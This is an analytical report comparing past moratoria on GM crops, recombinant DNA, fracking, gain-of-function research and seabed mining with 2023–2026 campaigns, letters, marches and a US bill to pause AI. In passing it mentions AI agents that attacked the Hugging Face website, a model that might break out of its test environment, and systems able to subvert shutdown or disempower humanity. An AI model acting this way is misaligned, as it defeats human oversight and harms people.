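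The European Union (EU) stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops after October 1998, though it never passed a law to do so. National governments voted on each crop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops when governments were deadlocked, but it chose not to.

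The five governments had set a specific condition, and the EU met it with laws in 2001 and 2003 that tightened safety assessment and required labels and tracing. In May 2004 the Commission ended the moratorium by approving an insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food, though not for planting.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in handling applications, and that six countries had banned EU-approved crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. The moratorium had ended two years earlier, and the decision did little to expand GM farming in Europe. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban planting for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, did so.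 In 2018 EU farmers grew roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The moratorium ended when its conditions were met, but the limits outlasted it. This was partly because the conditions required labels, which let shoppers avoid GM products and gave supermarkets a reason not to stock them. In Britain, companies also agreed not to plant GM crops commercially until field trials had measured the effect on wildlife. GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than ordinary varieties, and GM maize was better. The government approved the maize in March 2004, with conditions, but within weeks its maker, Bayer, gave it up as uneconomic, and nobody grew it.

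However, the limits leave a large gap for animal feed. European farmers feed their animals imported soya, most of it genetically modified, and the meat and milk need no GM label. Campaigners stopped the planting of GM crops and the sale of labelled GM food, which people could see, but had far less effect on feed.

The moratorium doesn't seem to have exhausted the movement. The Five Year Freeze kept campaigning after its five years ended, under the new name GM Freeze. One organisation's survival is weak evidence of how many volunteers remained, but national governments defended their bans for a decade after approvals resumed, and they probably wouldn't have done so if voters had lost interest.

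Gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species, has reopened the argument. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the GM rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments agreed on a separate law for these "new genomic techniques". It exempts plants from most GM rules if the changes are limited in number and kind and could also have come from conventional breeding. Seed bags for exempt plants must carry a label, but food made from them need not, and governments can't forbid planting them as they can with older GM crops. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller stay under the stricter rules. The limits won in the 1990s still apply to the products that people protested against, but the exemption covers much of what plant breeders now want to make.

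### Gene splicing, fracking and dangerous viruses

Scientists had earlier halted some of their own research on the techniques behind GM crops. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had ways to stop the organisms spreading.

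Researchers largely complied with the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

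This halt lasted about seven months and can be read as a success or a failure. The biologists had asked for time to work out precautions, and they got both. Anyone who had hoped for a public decision about whether to do the research at all got much less, because the people judging the hazards mostly wanted to do the experiments.

But the wider public did not necessarily want a longer halt. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents with no expertise in the field, who heard months of testimony and recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977.

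New York's halt on fracking had the opposite result. Fracking releases gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. In July 2008 Governor David Paterson ordered a new environmental review of large-scale fracking, and the state would issue no permits for it until the review was finished. The review took six years, longer than expected.

In 2010 the legislature passed its own moratorium, by 48 votes to 9 in the Senate and 93 to 43 in the Assembly. It would have expired the following May. Paterson vetoed it because it also covered conventional wells, and instead issued a narrower order that lasted slightly longer. Legislators who backed the bill were voting for a delay of only a few months, which probably helps explain the large majorities.

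Opponents of fracking in New York kept campaigning during the temporary halt. Dozens of towns used zoning rules to ban drilling, and in June 2014 the state's highest court upheld their right to do so. That September Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who wanted a statewide ban, won about a third of the vote against Governor Andrew Cuomo in the Democratic primary. In December, six weeks after Cuomo's re-election, his health commissioner reported that the risks were significant and the studies too uncertain to show that fracking could be done safely. He added that he would not want his child playing near a well. The administration announced a statewide ban and made it formal in 2015. The legislature wrote it into law in 2020.

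It had also become cheaper for New York to refuse drilling. Gas prices roughly halved between 2008 and 2014, and New Yorkers could burn gas from Pennsylvania, where companies had drilled thousands of wells. Reviewers could also study those wells. During a worldwide pause on AI, there would be no place where development continued for reviewers to study, so the evidence for ending or extending the pause would have to come from existing models.

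Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop some of this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. After a series of accidents in federal laboratories in 2014, a group of scientists called for stronger action. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, until the government had a policy for assessing them.

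The pause on gain-of-function research stopped just 21 projects, and the NIH soon exempted ten of them. A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of this research needed extra oversight. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals individually. Very few projects were reviewed in the first years, partly because the funding agencies chose which ones to send.

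The issue came back after Covid-19, when many politicians suspected that the pandemic had started in a laboratory. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and the NIH halted dozens of projects that summer. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the existing policy. They missed the deadline, so a halt meant to be short again had no clear end. The first pause had not settled the issue for good, and the second owed more to a change in politics than to the scientists who had campaigned in 2014.

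### Three words for a halt on the seabed

Mining companies want to collect metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which has 172 members, regulates them in international waters. Elizabeth Claire Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that commercial mining has not begun anywhere. Governments that want to hold mining back use three different terms.

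*A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area* (Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of halt, mainly by how each would end. A "precautionary pause" assumes that the problems can be solved, and governments could lift it whenever they agreed that enough had changed. A "moratorium" is a formal decision with stated conditions or a time limit, and lifting it would require an agreed procedure. A "ban" has no end date, although governments could still reverse it. No company could mine while any of the three was in force.

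The softest term is by far the most popular. In August 2024, according to the same researchers' list, 25 states wanted a precautionary pause, 6 wanted a moratorium and only France wanted a ban. By 1 August 2026 the total had grown from 32 to 46, according to Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026). Its title describes all 46 as supporting a moratorium, the middle term. Of the three countries that Greenpeace named as new supporters, Mauritius asked for a moratorium, but Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo backed a precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). Kenya, Malawi, Romania and Madagascar also chose "pause".

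In late 2022, France was already calling for a ban on seabed mining, while 11 other states wanted some kind of pause or moratorium, as The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Momentum Builds to Halt the Commencement of Seabed Mining in International Waters* (2022) shows. France was still the only state seeking a ban when the number supporting a ban, moratorium or pause reached 40, according to the trade publication GEO365. By then, even France had asked for less in negotiations. Its ocean ambassador proposed a precautionary pause of 10 to 15 years at the International Seabed Authority's 2025 assembly, according to allAfrica's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action*.

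Calling for a "pause" or "moratorium" almost certainly won support from states that would not have backed a ban. It is harder to say whether accepting "pause" won more states than "moratorium" alone would have. Campaigners count the two together, so a government gets the same credit for either and has no reason to choose "moratorium", the stronger word, though Britain and Canada did. Nobody tested the two words on separate groups of governments, and some that chose "pause" might have accepted "moratorium" if it had been the only option.

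These governments may also agree on little. Kenya wants a pause until there is "sufficient science", according to its principal secretary for mining, quoted in KBC's *Ocean conference*. Others are waiting for regulations, or for a way to share the profits. Singh and colleagues call the coalition a "patchwork umbrella" that could break up as some of the conditions are met. They add that none of these states has asked the ISA to stop writing its mining rules, and several have led parts of the negotiations. Impossible Metals, a mining company with an obvious interest in this reading, interprets the whole list of states as supporting properly regulated mining. That is largely right for any government that wants a pause only until the rules are ready.

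The forty-six states make up just over a quarter of the ISA's members. In 2023 five of them tried to have the assembly discuss a "precautionary recess", but a few delegations kept it off the agenda. The assembly debated a broader proposal in 2024 but made no decision. *Deep-sea mining* (blue News, 2026) reports that the 2026 session ended without mining rules. The lack of rules has held companies back more than any declaration, because the ISA's council said in 2023 that commercial mining should not start without them.

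The United States never joined the ISA and is considering applications to mine under its own law. In January 2026 it let companies apply to explore and mine at the same time. A subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day and expects an answer by early 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The United States also acted on its own after an earlier halt. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, that nobody should mine the international seabed until an international regime existed. The resolution was not binding, and in 1980 Congress passed the law the United States is using now.

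Halts on seabed mining within one country's waters have been easier to win. Norway will issue no deep-sea mining licences until at least the end of 2029, according to JURIST's *UN commends Norway decision to halt issuance of deep-sea mining licences*. In October 2026 Greenland's parliament, with 17 of its 31 members voting, unanimously told the government to draft a suspension until at least 2029. The subject had previously divided parliament, according to UA.News' *Greenland Parliament approves drafting law for pause in seabed mining* (2026). One member wanted the suspension to end on 31 December 2029, with a possible two-year extension, so that parliament could weigh the economic prospects later. Setting a date allowed supporters of future mining to vote with people who wanted a permanent halt.

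### Who decides that a halt is over

| Case | Who asked | Scope | Lifting condition | What came after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Eleven biologists | Two kinds of experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Guidelines, soon relaxed |
| GM crops in the EU, 1998–2004 | A broad coalition, then five governments | New approvals | Rules on labelling and tracing | Approvals for import, but very little planting |
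| Fracking in New York, 2008–14 | Residents, environmental groups and legislators | Permits for large-scale fracking | A finished state review | A ban, in statute since 2020 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Scientists worried about accidents | New federal money for some work on three kinds of virus | A new federal policy | Case-by-case review, then another halt in 2025 |
| Mining the international seabed | 46 states and many campaign groups | Commercial mining | Varies: enough science, agreed rules or a number of years | No ISA decision, and applications for American permits under review |

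Two of the four completed halts led to lasting limits, but four cases are too few to show how often a pause does so. Even if they were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. They are not a random sample, because people remember these cases for an unusual halt or an unusual sequel. A moratorium that expired quietly in a state legislature is much less likely to be listed here.

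The cases are more useful for comparing how halts end. New York's fracking halt and the gain-of-function pause had much the same condition for being lifted, that an official process finish first, but they had opposite results. This was partly because of who ran the process. New York's health commissioner worked for a governor who had just lost a third of his party's primary voters to an opponent of fracking. The virus policy came from science agencies that paid for the research and, on the whole, wanted it to continue. Asilomar was a more extreme case, because the researchers both set the condition and judged whether they had met it.

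In both cases where limits lasted, the technology also had organised opponents outside the profession, who kept working during the halt and could punish politicians or supermarkets. The scientists who asked for the other two halts had expertise but no comparable following. The opponents' continued work is some evidence against the fear that campaigners stop once they win a pause. But the nuclear freeze campaign shrank without winning one, so movements evidently decline for other reasons as well.

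How much people had to give up also mattered. Europeans could do without GM sweetcorn and New Yorkers could buy gas from a neighboring state, whereas biologists saw recombinant DNA as the future of their field. Frontier AI looks more like recombinant DNA in this respect, at least to the companies that build it. Most of the public would keep the models they already use, so they might lose little from a pause at first, but more as they missed further improvements.

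Irreplaceable's freeze would end when regulations gave the public a say. A government can meet that kind of condition by passing rules, as the EU did, and the outcome then depends on what the rules contain and whether anyone still objects. The Future of Life Institute's statement asks for strong public buy-in as well as scientific consensus. This would give people outside the field a veto, which they did not have at Asilomar, but only if someone were named to judge whether they had consented.

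Campaigners could also ask for a halt that renews automatically. Under an agreement in force since 2021, ten parties, including the United States, Russia and China, keep commercial fishing fleets out of the central Arctic Ocean for 16 years. After that, as Singh and colleagues explain, the halt renews every five years unless one of the parties objects. Supporters don't have to win the argument again at each renewal, but a single party can end the halt.

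## AI letters, petitions and marches, 2023 to 2026

The halts on GM crops and fracking had lasting effects partly because organised opponents kept campaigning while the halts were in force. Since 2023, campaigners for limits on AI have tried to build similar organised support with open letters, petitions and marches. All three count as mobilisation, though signing is much easier than marching.

A 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence gathered more signatures, from a politically wider group, than a 2023 call for a six-month pause. The size of street protests seems to have depended more on the news than on what the protesters demanded. The October 2026 walkout, which was backed by more organisations than any other protest, has no national turnout figure.

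### Three letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking AI labs to "immediately pause" the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It also asked for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), FLI stressed how little would stop, since other AI research could continue and products already on sale could remain available.

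Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Nearly all the people it named were from the technology industry, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI labs. The total had passed 30,000 by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). It stood at 31,810 on 3 August 2026, so nearly all the signatories signed in the first six months.

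Some signatories of the pause letter wanted to raise an alarm more than they wanted a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried* and found that few expected a pause to happen or agreed with the whole letter. The paper was coursework at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was not peer reviewed, although the interviewees approved how it presented their views.

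On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public consent, and reported more than 15,000 signatures that day. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, soon gave the total as more than 29,000, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, later put it at over 50,000.

On 26 July 2026, the website for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. About a week later, the institute's main website showed 134,015. Either more than 60,000 people signed during a week of heavy AI news, or the two sites count different things. Even the lower figure is more than twice the total for the 2023 letter.

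The 2025 signatories were also a more varied group. Hardin lists the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

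In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies make a much milder request. They ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require. They are not asking for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities*. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

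| Letter | What it asks for | Signatures | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | Six months or more without training models beyond GPT-4 | More than 1,100 on 29 March 2023; 31,810 on 3 August 2026 | Mostly researchers and technology executives, among those named at launch |
| FLI's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists and the public consent | More than 15,000 on 22 October 2025; 71,390 or 134,015 in summer 2026 | Scientists, clergy, celebrities, retired officials, and commentators from left and right |
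| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | 1,134 on 28 July 2026; 1,324 on 2 August 2026 | Employees of AI companies only |

### What the employees agreed on

Only employees could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so the share of staff who signed is more informative than the total. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company by its LinkedIn headcount. About 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, but the order is probably right. Support was stronger among senior leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

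OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, but some of their employees were reluctant to be identified. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public list from launch day, lists 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, as anonymous. If people hesitate to put their names to a request for preparation, presumably fewer would sign a call for a halt.

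Signatories' comments suggest that a stronger demand might have lost some of them. Vie McCoy of OpenAI opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause, but called this the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wrote that slowing down need not mean doing less research, and wanted more of that research to go into safety.

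Other signatories would have gone much further. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, signed in July and resigned in September, warning that the companies were gambling with everyone's lives.

Nate Soares complained that the letter played down the danger. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean a model that breaks out of its test environment, or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, assumed it was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. But if a government later granted the request by funding research into how to verify a slowdown, McCoy and Carroll might disagree about whether to use the results.

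By 12 September, Amodei was writing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. That fits the theory that people who accept a small request go on to accept a larger one. But several weeks of alarming news had come in between, and he might have changed his position even if he had not signed a letter in July.

### Why the 2025 coalition was wider

The two FLI letters differ in several ways besides how much they ask for, and some of these may matter more. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that asking for more brings in more people.

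The 2023 letter has been open for more than three years, longer than the 2025 statement, which had 15,000 signatures on its first day. The early counts aren't strictly comparable because FLI checks signatures before publishing them and may have done so faster in 2025. FLI also had partners that year such as Ekō, which brought in signatures from its own petition.

Famous signatories probably explain part of the difference in numbers. Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am have admirers who don't read technology news, and a conservative youth group had an obvious reason to cover a statement signed by Bannon and Beck. But the 2023 letter also had famous supporters, including Musk, and fame can't explain why Bannon and Rice were willing to sign the same text.

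The length of the text is a more plausible explanation. The 2025 demand is 30 words long, while the 2023 letter made many proposals, and anyone who disliked one of them had a reason not to sign. A partial test is the 22-word statement the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed AI scientists and the heads of leading labs first among the signatories, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, followed by philosophers, lawyers, economists and physicists.

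A short text in 2023 attracted experts from many fields, but the organisation did not present them as an alliance of left and right. It may not have tried to build one, since it aimed to show that experts took the risk seriously. Brevity seems to make a wide coalition easier to build but does not guarantee one.

Public worry had also grown by 2025, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the demand. The 2023 letter, which is still open, is a poor comparison. It has gained fewer than 2,000 signatures since September 2023, but few people would sign a call to pause at GPT-4 after companies had released much more powerful models.

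The demands also differed in what people would have to give up. The 2023 pause would have stopped work in progress at the leading labs. The 2025 prohibition would last much longer, but it covers a technology that did not exist, so a signatory could support it and still be enthusiastic about AI, as many were. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Donald Trump, wanted companies to develop tools for curing diseases rapidly. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted AI for medicine and national security, and objected to systems that imitate people and sell advertising.

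The statement's success is good evidence that campaigners can ask for an open-ended halt without losing conservatives or celebrities, but only weak evidence that those people would support halting the AI systems companies are building now.

The coalition did not widen in every direction either. Altman and Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, were not among the names that FLI publicised in 2025. Nor did having Trump supporters on the list mean that the White House agreed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering only a week earlier. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

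Critics said that the statement gave no details of how a prohibition would work. One of them, the policy analyst Dean Ball, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, by which time he had joined OpenAI. He wrote then that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan for one. The lack of detail seems to have put him off the prohibition, and he supported the letter because it asked for such details to be worked out. The writer Scott Alexander and others had defended the statement by arguing that public agreement comes first and encourages people to fill in the details. Nobody knows whether the 2025 statement helped to produce the 2026 letter, but the order of events is consistent with Alexander's view.

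### Marches for a pause

PauseAI wants frontier development to stop until it is safe, while StopAI wants nobody ever to build AI smarter than humans. PauseAI's marches have drawn up to a few hundred people, and StopAI's blockades of OpenAI's doors only a handful. The difference probably has more to do with tactics than with the appeal of a permanent ban, because StopAI's activists risk arrest while PauseAI keeps its protests legal.

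Pull the Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, uses disruptive tactics, but its demand is milder than its name suggests. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies should develop AI. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, an Argentine site's copy of a British news report, puts the group's membership at about 300 and describes how four members planned to disrupt a technology industry dinner. As with Just Stop Oil, people may hear the group's name without learning what it demands.

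In February 2026 Pull the Plug and PauseAI marched together in London, asking the heads of AI companies to support a pause in principle. Transformer estimated the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including people at the assembly afterwards, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Both are far above the few dozen who came to a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

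The marchers wanted different things. A musician proposed licences for legitimate uses of AI instead of a complete ban. Three picture-book authors and illustrators complained that companies had taken their work. Many marchers talked about data centres and water. A computing graduate doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but still worried about extinction. The request that company heads back a pause in principle was broad enough for all of them to march for it.

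PauseAI's British branch marched again in London in November, this time for a pause in development itself. Yeni Şafak reports only "hundreds" of marchers, which is too vague to show whether the larger demand attracted more people or fewer. All three protesters it quotes were worried about extinction or loss of control. They may not be typical, since a reporter chose them, but one would expect a narrower range of worries at a march that PauseAI organised without Pull the Plug.

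Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI rose sharply after events in the news, while the group's demand stayed the same. According to the report on Formosa Deportiva, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, when the group held protests in Paris, London and Berlin. That is more than 13 times the rate before July. The figures appear to come from PauseAI itself, and signing up takes less effort than attending a protest. Still, none of these protests shows a difference between two demands that is close to thirteenfold.

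Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco for its conditional pause in March and July 2026. The highest newspaper estimate of the July crowd was about twice the lowest. A gap that size is normal for a moving crowd, but it is as large as most differences in turnout between AI marches. According to the Hindustan Times, the marchers included students, AI professionals and long-standing residents. Aleesa Carbo, a student who researches AI safety, doubted that marching would be enough on its own but hoped it would prompt people to contact their representatives.

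| Date | Place | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A pause | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | Company heads should support a pause in principle | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, according to organisers |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | A pause by all major developers together | Just over 200 to about 400 |
| 20 October 2026 | More than 50 American cities | A freeze on AI development | No national figure; about two dozen outside OpenAI's office |
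| November 2026 | London | A pause, and tighter regulation | "Hundreds" |
| November 2026 | Seven American cities | Google's AI out of schools | No figure |

### "Freeze AI Now"

The walkout of 20 October 2026 was the most ambitious of these protests. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, took the word "freeze" from the nuclear campaign of 1982 and appealed to many grievances at once. Its website listed careers, backyards, privacy and human lives among the things people would refuse to sacrifice for AI companies' profits. It also quoted AI researchers and executives on the danger of extinction.

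The 18 partner organisations have equally varied interests, including nursing, the climate, youth politics and women's rights, but no well-known conservative organisation is among them. The superintelligence statement had broader political support, since it united individuals from opposing camps over a single worry. The freeze brought together a wider range of causes, but the groups behind it came from roughly the same political camp.

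News outlets described even the national demand differently. Denver7 reported that regulations giving the public a say would be enough to end the freeze. WTXL, a television station in Florida, reported three conditions: more public say, a share in the economic benefits and stronger safety protections. The longer list gives more people a reason to join, but it also makes the freeze harder to lift, because someone would have to decide how large a share of the benefits is enough.

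Local organisers then added demands of their own:

- In downtown Denver, the organiser who also wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres held the rally outside the state's Public Utilities Commission. At the Colorado School of Mines in nearby Golden, the student who led the walkout talked about cheating with chatbots, the climate, and programmers who graduate into a poor job market.
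- In Boston, Boston 25 News (2026) heard an organiser ask for a freeze until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association had a different list, beginning with "educators, not ed-tech". One student just wanted more regulation.
- At Florida A&M University, students working with the group Dream Defenders concentrated on AI surveillance. One also objected to employers whose software rejects applicants before a recruiter has seen them.

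The slogan brought together people who want different things. That need not be a weakness, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. But even a complete freeze on new development would leave several of these problems unsolved, including much of what the teachers and the Florida students were protesting about. Students could still cheat with existing chatbots, and employers and police forces could keep using the software they have.

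Officials could keep data centres out of a state, remove chatbots from classrooms and restrict surveillance without slowing frontier training. The partners who joined because they feared extinction might then lose some of their allies, who would already have what they wanted. The nuclear freeze campaign had less of this problem because stopping new missiles was at least a step towards what most of its supporters wanted.

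A few local news reports are limited evidence of what protesters want. Reporters tend to ask people about their own lives, and a student who talks about job applications may also want to stop frontier training. Nobody seems to have surveyed the crowds. A short questionnaire at a few sites, asking people which concession would satisfy them, would reveal more than further interviews about why they came.

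No one appears to have published a national turnout figure. WTXL reported beforehand that organisers expected protests at more than 50 locations, and UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing the broadcaster France 24, reported afterwards that protests took place in more than 50 cities. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) named seven universities from which organisers expected students, while the station's report on the day described only "some students" walking out at colleges such as Northeastern.

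If each of 50 sites had drawn about two dozen people, as the protest outside OpenAI's office did, the national total would have been about 1,200, three times the highest estimate for the July march in San Francisco. The real total could be several times larger or smaller, because turnout at one small protest on a weekday afternoon is a poor guide to turnout at a rally outside the Massachusetts State House. Even 10,000 people would have been about 1% of the crowd in Central Park in 1982.

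### A narrower protest three weeks later

In November 2026 an alliance of parents' groups held rallies in seven American cities that targeted only Google's AI in schools. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes the New York rally, where parents, teachers, union members and artists stood outside Google's headquarters while younger children drew pictures. Some of the same kinds of people supported the freeze, but the demand at these rallies matched the protesters' complaint. No turnout figure is available for these rallies either.

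The parents had a partial win before the rallies. On Election Day, just over a week earlier, Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators opted in. The rallies came too late to cause that decision, but months of complaints from parents may have contributed to it. New York City had also introduced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many younger pupils.

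These concessions did not satisfy everyone. Kelly Clancy, a mother of three, belongs to a coalition that wants a two-year pause in all the city's public schools. She had logged in to her children's school accounts and found that pupils could still reach Google's chatbot on phones and tablets. When her 12-year-old typed an insult about AI, the chatbot replied that it was there to listen. The demand on Google was specific, so she could check within minutes whether the company had met it.

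## Which limits lawmakers and local governments take up

State laws on audits and transparency and local votes against data centres have got further than any attempt to halt AI development, judged by whether they have won sponsors, then votes, then a rule that takes effect. The most ambitious attempt at a halt, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is still in committee. Halting frontier AI development would almost certainly need national legislation, whereas New York City could impose its one-year moratorium on classroom AI without Congress.

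### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill is best known for the ban, which would be permanent, but the temporary pause would probably have a larger immediate effect. The pause covers "advanced" systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year.

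The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4. The threshold is therefore close to the one in FLI's 2023 letter, which few companies had approached at the time. By 2026, the threshold would cover all the leading developers and probably many smaller ones.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Unlike the conditional pause, this one would require American companies to stop whether or not their foreign rivals did. The bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out. But a strict rule against modifying them might prevent a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, and safety campaigners presumably don't want that.

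The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. The president would appoint its secretary, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. A president could therefore shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and accepting weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The outcome would depend heavily on the president, just as the outcomes of the halts on fracking and gain-of-function research depended heavily on who was in charge.

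Companies that wanted to build or sell advanced AI after the pause would need a charter from the department (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). These requirements are mandatory safety standards, which most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred to a ban. Congress could keep them and drop the bill's two halts, much as it kept the name of the nuclear freeze but removed most of the substance.

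Under the bill, company decision-makers and individuals acting without a company could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the law. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. In Gamson's terms, that would displace an opponent, but only one that had broken the law.

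Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits their view of the danger, but it may have made the bill easier to attack. The headlines of Stan's and HK01's articles both mention jail but not that the pause is temporary.

### What the bill counts as superintelligence

The sponsors described the systems they wanted to ban in three different ways within three weeks. The first description is in a 3 September press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the second is in the accompanying summary.

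| Text | Ability compared with humans | Power over people | Other dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow governments | Also banned, for example the ability to subvert shutdown commands |
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | A new agency would look for them and supervise their removal |
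| Bill, 23 September | Exceeds humans across most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Restricted as "precursor characteristics" |

The first column can determine whether a model is banned. Suppose a model equals human experts in 45 out of 100 kinds of intellectual work, beats them in another 20 and is worse at the rest. The summary's definition would ban it because it matches or exceeds experts in 65 kinds of work, surely a "broad range", but the bill's first definition would not, because the model exceeds them in only 20. Going by FLI's survey, the change probably made the ban more popular.

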